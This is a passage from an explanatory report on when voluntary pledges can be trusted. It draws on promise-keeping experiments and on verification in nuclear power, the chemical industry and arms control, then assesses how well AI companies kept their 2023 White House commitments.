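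The penalty includes whatever the company loses when people find out it broke a promise, such as customers, staff or government contracts, and the law can add a fine. In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf (2007) worked out conditions under which reputation alone can enforce agreements in a community whose members deal only with people who have never wrongly broken one. But those members must be able to refuse to deal with someone who has. An army that depends on one company's AI models may object to a broken promise and still renew the contract.

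A penalty can also deter less than its size suggests. A company with $120 million can't pay a $200 million penalty, and a chief executive who expects to retire before anyone notices the broken promise may not care what the company pays later. The size of the gain is a more serious problem. If breaking a promise would give a developer a lead worth $100 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion to deter it at the same 50% chance of detection, and the developer might by then be powerful enough to avoid paying.

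Strong penalties can also hinder the growth of trust. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) cites an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which binding contracts had this effect because people credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour. Their reasoning was sound, because a company's good conduct under a heavy penalty reveals little about what it would do if the penalty lapsed.

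### What people do after promising

The deterrence condition gives a promise no force of its own. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested whether that is right with pairs of strangers at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1. Each pair played once, and an A who got nothing never learned whether B had rolled the die.

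A selfish B would take the $14, so a sensible A would stay out. Yet 44% of Bs chose to roll when nobody could send a message. When B could first write A a note, 67% of Bs rolled, and the share of pairs in which A trusted and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Notes from A to B made no significant difference.

Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which staying out paid each player $7. Across both versions, 38 of the 48 Bs who wrote a promise rolled (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who could have promised but didn't (33%). These figures give a real multiplier to compare with the invented ones. Of the 52 Bs who rolled, 73% had promised to, and of the 39 who didn't roll, 26% had. A promise therefore multiplied the odds that B would roll by nearly 3. The multiplier would have been 1 if Bs who rolled and Bs who didn't had been equally likely to promise.

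But the Bs chose whether to promise, so the difference may come partly from cooperative people being more likely to promise and partly from the effect of promising itself. The gap was also much larger in the $7 version, where 83% of promisers and 16% of the others rolled, than in the $5 version, where 75% and 56% did.

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure, designed to rule out the possibility that the students were trying to impress the experimenters. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. The wording of the promise seems to matter more. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let B send only a bare, ready-made promise or nothing, and people then behaved much as they had when no messages were possible. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a pledge that many companies sign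 in identical words, although companies that spent weeks negotiating the words might feel more bound by them.

Two theories could explain why someone would keep a promise to a stranger they will never meet again. Charness and Dufwenberg proposed guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike giving others less than they think those others expect. On that theory, a promise works by raising expectations. The other theory is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects.

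Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these explanations with an experiment on 192 students in Jena, Germany. The students exchanged messages in anonymous pairs, and a computer then chose one of each pair to decide between the same options as B, in euros. The computer then gave half of the deciders a new partner. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the partners did not know they had been switched. Someone who had received a promise therefore expected just as much after a switch as before it.

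Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they still faced the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time when they faced someone who had received the same promise from another student. They thought both kinds of partner had about the same expectations. Apparently they felt bound by their own promises, and much less by expectations that someone else had created.

A chief executive who inherits a predecessor's pledge is somewhat like an experimental participant who inherits a stranger's promise, except that the chief executive also takes on the organisation's obligations. It still seems worth checking whether the people who made a pledge are in charge, and asking new leaders to repeat it in their own words. The sums in these experiments were also small. Keeping a promise meant giving up $4, and a fifth of Charness and Dufwenberg's promisers didn't do it.

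### Agreements within a group

AI companies sometimes make promises to each other, or join their rivals in making promises to a government. The closest experiments concern shared resources such as fishing grounds, where each person gains by taking more but everyone loses if they all do. In these experiments, members of a group repeatedly divide tokens between a shared resource and an outlet with a fixed return, much as a villager might divide the week between fishing and a factory job. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports that groups who could not talk earned an average of 37% of the maximum available when each member had 10 tokens, and −3%, a small loss, when each had 25.

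Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, then changed the rules in three ways. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, some could penalise each other but not talk, and some could talk once and then impose penalties. Ostrom later reported in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that talking alone reduced overuse and raised joint earnings, so promises had an effect even without enforcement. Groups that agreed on both a plan and penalties for breaking it came closest to the maximum. Janssen, Lee and Tyson note that other researchers have replicated the effects of both talking and penalties.

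*Role of Information in Governing* (2013) reports another such experiment, in which groups that could communicate found it harder to build effective arrangements when they had limited information about each other's actions. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have this problem, since much of their research is secret. They could also keep an agreement that suited them but left the public exposed, whereas Ostrom's participants were protecting a resource they all shared.

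### Promises after a betrayal

A company often makes its most emphatic promises just after it has let people down. Schweitzer and colleagues studied promises made after a letdown with 262 participants, who each received $6 in every round and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Half of the participants also received notes before the first two rounds falsely promising them $12. Before the third round, the partner sent some participants a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither.

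Among participants who had lost money but heard no lies, a promise alone raised the probability of passing in round three by 58 percentage points. This advantage fell to 15 points by round five and to about zero in the long-run estimate, because participants without a promise also came to trust the partner after seeing him return $9 several times. An apology alone had no significant effect on the recovery of trust.

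Lies made trust much harder to recover. They reduced the immediate effect of a new promise by 51 points, leaving about 7. Even after a run of fair rounds, participants who had heard lies and received no further message were an estimated 37 points less likely to pass in the long run than those who had only lost money. That estimate is a projection from seven rounds. The experiment also made recovery fairly easy, because participants saw what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money. In contrast, outsiders who have stopped dealing with a company may never see its behaviour improve.

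The lies still paid for a while. With no later promise or apology, a real partner following the script would have earned an average of $12.92 a round in the first two rounds by lying, compared with $8.30 without the lies. In the next four rounds, he would have averaged $3.31 a round instead of $5.20. After six rounds, the liar would still have been ahead, by $39.08 to $37.40. At the estimated long-run rates of $4.71 a round with the lies and $8.04 without them, he would have fallen behind in the seventh round, so lying would have been profitable only for someone about to leave.

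### Writing a promise that someone can break

If a company promises only to be "responsible", nobody can show that it broke its word, so the chance of detection in the deterrence condition is practically zero. The promise has to be specific enough that some possible event would clearly break it. It also needs a deadline, because otherwise a company that hasn't published the test results it promised can keep saying that it intends to. Even a specific promise with a deadline does little if only insiders can see whether the company has kept it.

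The penalty then has to be large enough to satisfy the condition, and the company must not have a cheaper way to avoid it. If breaking a promise would gain a company $100 million but certainly bring a $300 million penalty, the company would rewrite the promise first if doing so led to only $20 million of bad publicity. An informative commitment is therefore specific, dated, observable, costly to break and hard for its author to rewrite.

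A commitment can be informative before anyone has kept or broken it. If 60% of trustworthy companies would sign it and only 20% of opportunists would, signing triples the odds that a company is trustworthy. A vague announcement that 95% of both groups would make doesn't change the odds.

Here is an invented pledge of the vague kind:

> We are committed to testing our most advanced models thoroughly, and we will not release any model that poses unacceptable risks.

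A version that meets the five conditions might read:

> From 1 March 2027, we will give Evaluator X full access to any model we train with more computing power than all our earlier ones, for at least 30 days before we sell it. X will measure how often the model helps untrained people pass a biological weapons test, under scoring rules X published in advance. If more than 10% of them pass, we will not sell the model until X confirms that new safeguards have brought the figure below 10%. X will publish its result within 14 days, even if we disagree with it. We have placed $250 million with a trustee, who will give it to a public health charity if an independent arbitrator finds that we broke this promise. We can change these terms only with the trustee's consent and six months' public notice, and no change will apply to a model X has begun to test.

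The $250 million would deter a company from breaking the promise for a gain of $100 million as long as the chance of detection was above 40%. It probably would be, since anyone could see that the company was selling the model without a report from X. The new version still lets the company use a dangerous model in its own laboratories, and it doesn't cover a model that became more capable without extra computing power. But a critic can find those gaps by reading the new version, which isn't possible with the vague one, and can argue for closing them before they matter.

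Rigid promises have a disadvantage too. If researchers discover that a test measures the wrong thing, a company that cannot change its rules would have to keep using it. The rewritten pledge therefore allows changes with consent and notice. Demanding large deposits could also lead companies to promise less, and honest companies may hesitate along with opportunists if they fear that an arbitrator will misjudge them. Probably no wording avoids this completely.

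### The case for stated intentions

Few companies would sign anything so strict, so the choice is often between a weaker promise and none. A weaker promise can still be useful, even with no penalty attached, as long as it is specific. If a company promises to test a model for 30 days and takes nine, a critic can easily show that the test was shorter than promised. Without that promise, the critic would first have to argue about how much testing is enough.

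A company's stated intentions also influence its conduct through its employees. Some will have taken the job because of them, and may have repeated them to friends or job applicants. If Vanberg's result carries over to workplaces, employees who gave their own word will feel more bound by it than those who only know that the public expects something. A written commitment also gives a cautious engineer something to cite to a manager, which is much easier than arguing from conscience alone. Even an executive who doesn't care about promises may have to consider how many employees would resign if the company broke one. Public expectations add to this pressure, because a company that has advertised its caution has more to lose from a reckless release than one that never mentioned it.

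Stated intentions matter most where there is no track record, as with a system that could replace a company's own researchers. A promise about such a system will also be untested, and the temptation to break it could be larger than any the company has faced. But the company can rehearse parts of an unprecedented decision. If it promises that it could shut down a model within an hour, it can run the shutdown twice a year and let an outsider time it.

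## What checking added to pledges in nuclear power, chemicals and arms control

Verification is a check by someone other than the actor that a claim about its conduct is true. Having an outsider time a shutdown drill is a small example. AI companies have not faced such checks for long enough to show how much checking adds to a promise. Nuclear power, chemicals and arms control have a longer history, in which actors made similar pledges but faced very different checks. American nuclear utilities and chemical companies both promised to police themselves after disasters, but only the utilities let people from other companies inspect their plants from the start. Most governments have promised to build neither nuclear nor biological weapons, but only the nuclear promise came with inspectors.

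### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of other American reactors realised that one company's mistake could damage them all, and later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every organisation directly responsible for running a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since. In 2007 INPO had 27 members, whose dues paid for most of its budget and whose executives filled its board.

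That resembles the conflict of interest in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model, where a marketplace profits by overrating its sellers, except that a utility gains nothing when INPO overrates another company's badly run plant. An accident there could turn the public against the utility's own reactors. Each member therefore has a reason to want strict inspection of the others, even if it would prefer leniency for itself.

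About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people evaluates each plant. The team includes reactor operators and other specialists from other utilities. Unlike the Boeing employees who checked parts of the 737 MAX for the regulator, they are judging another company's work. They look at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watch the plant's staff go through exercises in a simulator. They compare what they see with written objectives that INPO and the industry developed together, which often go beyond what the law requires. The company then commits to specific corrections, and the next evaluation team checks whether they worked.

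At the end, the company's chief executive privately receives a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin of safety is substantially reduced). Chief executives also learn each other's ratings. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes a conference where the heads of the utilities meet and all the plants receive grades. A low grade is embarrassing there because the others run similar plants and are hard to fool with excuses.

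INPO can also put pressure on a company through its insurance. Members who belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer, let it read INPO's evaluation reports for anything that might affect whether a plant is insurable. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership, which would make insurance harder to get. According to its 2007 report, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

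The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a plant to close, is the backstop for this system. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, but it encourages companies to show them to the NRC and must make sure that defects companies are legally required to report reach the agency. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice chose to reveal its assessment of a plant to the NRC.

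Confidentiality probably makes the evaluations franker, since a plant manager may admit more if the admission won't turn up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But it also prevents the public from using INPO's reports to judge a particular plant. INPO has defended this confidentiality quite firmly, and complained to the NRC about the use of performance indicators to compare plants and put pressure on utilities (INPO 1989).

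### What happened at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows what peer inspection could do and where it failed. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, sent a history of the plant's problems to the board of its operator, Philadelphia Electric Company (1988), which forwarded his letter to the NRC.

INPO's evaluators found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They came back earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. At the meeting that followed, the company's managers were so defensive that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter about it. In October 1986 the evaluators found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

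On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. A company investigation then heard allegations that essentially all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Interviewees described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", in a statement quoted by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group.

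INPO had correctly identified a management problem more than two years before the shutdown. But Pate's chronology doesn't mention sleeping operators until the shutdown itself. That is not very surprising, since a scheduled visit is better at finding a neglected pump or a poor training programme than at catching behaviour that staff can stop for a fortnight.

INPO also couldn't make the company act on its findings. Peer inspection had raised the chance of detection, but the penalty was still too small to satisfy the deterrence condition. Even the NRC's order didn't change the managers' attitude at once. In September 1987 INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 and found many problems that had recurred since 1984. At an October meeting, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him all this when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to let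 INPO see its investigation files.

By the time Philadelphia Electric forwarded Pate's letter, it had accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response, hired 29 people from outside and started looking for a new head of its nuclear operations. The managers probably listened because the NRC had the power to keep the reactors closed. But INPO's years of detailed criticism made it harder for them to blame everything on the operators.

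The industry as a whole did improve. INPO reports that a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it was capable of and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. Industrial accidents and radiation doses to staff had both fallen by a factor of seven. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC supervised the same plants and there were no American plants outside INPO to compare them with. Owners also had a financial reason to improve, since a plant that shuts down less often sells more electricity.

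Not every company improved. In 1997, 18 years after INPO was founded, it told the board of Commonwealth Edison, a large Illinois utility, that the company's nuclear programme "has never run well", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Expert Panel Blasts Nuke Plant Operator*.

### Responsible Care and its missing inspectors

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded at the end of the 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

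Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government thinks lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe. Such a code may therefore reflect an industry's reputation more than its virtue.

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have a programme for reducing pollution but did not specify how much to reduce it, so a company could in principle comply by saving paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not expelled any for poor compliance when King and Lenox wrote their study in 2000.

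King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the emissions that American factories have to report to the government, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and branch of the industry, because a large pesticide factory will usually pollute more than a small soap factory, even if its managers are more careful.

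Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That method compares a company's progress during membership with its progress outside it, so it relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that Responsible Care slowed members' improvement is therefore weak, but King and Lenox found no sign that it helped.

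The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and that total alone could give the false impression that the programme had worked. King and Lenox compared the years before and after the programme began and found that non-members had started to improve faster, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to them, while members had carried on at about the same pace. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

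Later research made the result on pollution look worse. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

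*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership did reduce accidents, by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Companies may have more reason to prevent accidents than pollution, because an explosion wrecks their own factory, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A company may therefore keep a promise to prevent explosions without anyone checking, but if it does so out of self-interest, its neighbours have little reason to expect it to keep promises that mainly protect them.

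Meanwhile the programme may have protected members' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. If so, companies gained from belonging because it made them easier to trust, even though the evidence on their emissions was getting no better.

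### What changed with outside certification

Outsiders could see quite early that the programme wasn't working as advertised. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about policies the facilities were supposed to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions. The association introduced visits by industry peers in 1996, but these weren't audits and didn't identify breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

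In 2002 the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, decided to require certification by outsiders. The requirement began in 2005, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. The change is useful for judging what outside checks add, because the programme and its members otherwise stayed largely the same.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years, though accidents may already have been hard to reduce further. These results don't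 rule out a modest benefit, but they don't suggest that outside certifiers transformed the programme.

The most likely explanation is that the outsiders were checking companies' management systems. According to Quality Digest, a certificate shows that a company's operations conform to one of two management system specifications. A company can pass by setting targets, writing procedures, following them and recording the results, even if its targets are undemanding. An auditor can accurately confirm all this without establishing what people living next to the factory most want to know.

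The programme now requires companies to publish performance figures. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. Without figures for similar factories outside the programme, a reader can't tell whether membership contributed to the reduction.

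INPO was different partly because it made visits from the start, and partly because ignoring it could eventually lead an insurer or regulator to step in. It also stays out of public campaigns and lobbying for nuclear power because it believes they would damage its credibility. The chemical association tried to improve its members' conduct while also protecting them from government intervention. Those two aims can conflict, as they did in the oil industry. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the oil companies' trade association for years resisted a rule requiring complete safety management systems, and the government was able to introduce one only after the 2010 blowout. The commission concluded that industry self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

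### How inspectors count nuclear material

Governments have made similar promises about nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. These countries must also declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to a bomb. These checks are called safeguards.

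They begin with bookkeeping. A plant records its stock and everything that comes in or goes out, and inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

If a store began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and sent out 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors can find only 102 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as possibly enough for one bomb. Inspectors count items, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They also put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. The seals and cameras are particularly useful at large plants, where measurement is not precise enough to detect such a small loss. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, ten times the amount that might make a bomb.

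Inspectors can make cheating risky without opening every container. Suppose a government declares 100 sealed containers and has secretly emptied ten of them. If inspectors choose 20 at random, they have about a 90% chance of opening at least one empty container.

But suppose the government has left those 100 containers alone and made more plutonium at a secret plant. Inspectors who opened every container on the list would still not find it. They would know that the declaration was correct (everything in it was true) but not whether it was complete (nothing was missing from it).

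### What Iraq left out

Iraq had accepted safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material where it should have been. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council demanded that it give up any nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors search for one.

Inspectors discovered a large secret effort in Iraq to enrich uranium for a bomb. One of its main methods used huge electromagnets, much as the United States had in the Second World War. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. The government tried to hide the equipment, and in June 1991 its guards fired warning shots when inspectors photographed lorries taking it away.

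Safeguards at declared sites had done roughly what governments designed them to do. They may have influenced where Iraq cheated, since taking material from a site that inspectors visited was riskier than working in a building they didn't. Checking only part of what an actor does gives a determined cheat a reason to move the cheating to the unchecked part.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors better ways to check whether a country has declared everything it should. A government that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. It must also declare relevant research and the manufacture of certain equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal what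 people have done there. They also compare the declaration with satellite pictures, trade records and scientific papers. Trade records may show, for example, that a country that says it has no enrichment programme has bought the parts for one.

These measures force a cheat to keep many different kinds of evidence consistent and give inspectors somewhere to start looking, but they can't prove that a secret plant doesn't exist. The protocol also applies only to governments that accept it, and the IAEA words its conclusions accordingly. It may eventually be able to say that all nuclear material in a country with the protocol in force has remained in peaceful use, but if the country has only the older kind of full safeguards agreement, the IAEA says this only about declared material.

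### How South Africa made itself believable

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Its claim to have declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made was harder to prove. Inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much it could have produced, and compared that estimate with the declared stock.

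In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk publicly admitted that South Africa had built nuclear bombs and later dismantled them. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team, which studied the records of the dismantling and visited the sites where South Africa had made and stored the weapons. Inspectors also watched South Africa disable the nuclear test shafts it had dug in the Kalahari Desert.

The inspectors could conclude only that they had found nothing to suggest South Africa's declaration was incomplete. Reconstructing more than a decade of production leaves some uncertainty, and the government had destroyed many of its weapons documents before the inspectors could read them. Their finding was still far better evidence than de Klerk's word, because a false declaration would have had to agree with the plant's records, the remaining uranium and whatever inspectors found at sites they asked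 to visit. But the government wanted to be believed, so although the case shows how an honest government can prove its honesty, it is weak evidence of how well the same methods would expose a dishonest one.

### A treaty with nobody to check it

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty provided for no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there.

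The Soviet Union was one of the convention's original sponsors, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States doubted this but had no right to send inspectors. The outside world learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

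The lack of inspectors may also have encouraged the cheating indirectly. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was still making biological weapons. The American government had ended its programme, but without inspections it had no good way to demonstrate this to a suspicious rival.

Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose commercial secrets and research on defence against biological attack. The first objection has some merit. Plutonium has few uses and a bomb takes kilograms of it, but bacteria can be grown from a small sample. A fermentation tank that makes vaccines today could make a weapon next month, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. Even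 so, inspectors could have asked why a supposed vaccine factory needed so much capacity, and its managers would have had to keep their answers consistent for years.

### What these comparisons can't settle

Checking alone is too simple an explanation for why INPO and nuclear safeguards worked while Responsible Care and the Biological Weapons Convention failed. King and Lenox, drawing on work by Joseph Rees, note that INPO oversaw fewer companies, that government regulation reduced competition between them, and that the NRC could punish those that misbehaved. Any of these might have produced better conduct even with weaker inspections.

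The two treaties are even less alike. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the Soviet Union keep its nuclear weapons, so it never had to choose between complying and seeking them, as Iraq did. Many countries that gave up on nuclear weapons had a powerful ally to protect them, or didn't want the expense. We can't credit inspectors with all that restraint, particularly since Iraq cheated while inspectors were visiting. A government that plans to cheat might also refuse to sign a treaty with strong inspections, and the remaining members would then look more trustworthy even if the inspections hadn't changed anyone's behaviour.

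The 2005 change in Responsible Care's rules is the cleanest comparison available, and it suggests that hiring an outside auditor may not be enough. Iraq and Peach Bottom help explain why. An inspector can confirm things that don't matter much, miss what an actor hides, or find the right problem but have no means of getting it fixed. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which gives King's later views, says that effective programmes evaluate compliance clearly and impartially and also use pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

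### How far AI resembles these cases

Like nuclear power, AI has few important actors. There are fewer frontier AI developers than INPO had members. A disaster at one developer could bring strict laws or public anger on the rest, so they have some reason to care about each other's safety.

But AI companies are much fiercer rivals than the utilities were. An engineer from one AI company could learn a great deal of use to a competitor from a week inside another, whereas a utility gained little advantage from learning how a neighbour maintained its pumps. Inspectors who work for neither company are more practical, although a developer might still cite secrecy to keep them away from embarrassing material, as governments could in arms control.

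The distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one applies to AI almost unchanged. A developer could publish accurate test results for every model on a list but leave out the model its own researchers use. To find the omission, an inspector would need to ask what else the company's computers had been used for, just as the IAEA asks about purchases and buildings as well as declared uranium.

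AI models are much harder to count than plutonium, though, because copying a model leaves the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stock. Computer chips are easier to count, and large data centres are difficult to hide. But knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are training, just as finding a fermentation tank doesn't reveal what it is producing.

AI also changes faster than anything INPO or the IAEA inspects. A reactor can run for decades with the same basic design, so a report on it may remain useful until the next visit two years later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

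## How AI companies score on the pledges they made to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about developing AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous faults (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to mark AI-generated pictures and sound so that people could recognise them. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

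Few of these promises meet the conditions for an informative commitment. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains no deadlines or penalties. Some of its wording is so broad that it is hard to imagine what would break it, such as when companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy. The companies promised to publish reports on important new models, including how they had tested them, but for most of the other promises they didn't agree to show outsiders anything. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best model the company already had.

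### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording, and gave every company a one or a zero on each. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and news reports did not count.

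Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 76%. Roughly half of the final scores were ones, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Many of the indicators evidently required judgement. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic had 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 4 (13%). The average was 53%, though Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract of the published version.

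The companies did worst on protecting model weights. In the headline figures, they averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. In the detailed tables, the average is 23% and ten companies scored zero, because Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models, gets full marks by default for not developing frontier models. No company that develops frontier models got full marks in either set of figures.

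### From a promise to a score

One of the three indicators for model weights concerns theft by employees. The companies promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues assessed whether each company runs such a programme for its models or AI services. They dropped the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, presumably because nobody outside the company could judge either.

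Anthropic scored one because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but it scored zero because there was no clear sign that it used the service to protect its own AI. OpenAI also scored zero, though the researchers cite a 2024 news article about it hiring someone to investigate its employees, which suggests that the company may have been building a programme without describing it in public.

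A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. How worrying a zero is depends on how likely a company that had kept the promise would be to say so. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has an insider threat programme, that half of the companies with one mention it publicly, and that no company without one does. A zero then lowers the chance from 50% to 33%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have sensible reasons to keep quiet about security, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

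A score of zero is much stronger evidence of inaction when the promised action has to be public to work. The companies promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, and a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports. Eight companies scored zero on this pledge, so most of them probably had no such scheme.

The average score of 34% for these rewards is somewhat harsh, though. The White House text lets a company either set up new rewards for AI or add AI to an existing scheme, but Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each did only one of the two, so they scored 50%. If either is enough to keep the promise, half of the 16 companies kept it in full.

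### What a point doesn't show

Some points were very easy to get. All 16 companies earned one for describing what their models can do, which they also do to advertise them. All 16 earned another for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a large consortium set up by a US government agency. Anthropic received four of its 24 points by default, in the category for marking AI-generated pictures and sound, because it makes no models that produce them. Seven of Palantir's 14 points in the tables came from similar defaults.

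Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when its other actions undermined that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

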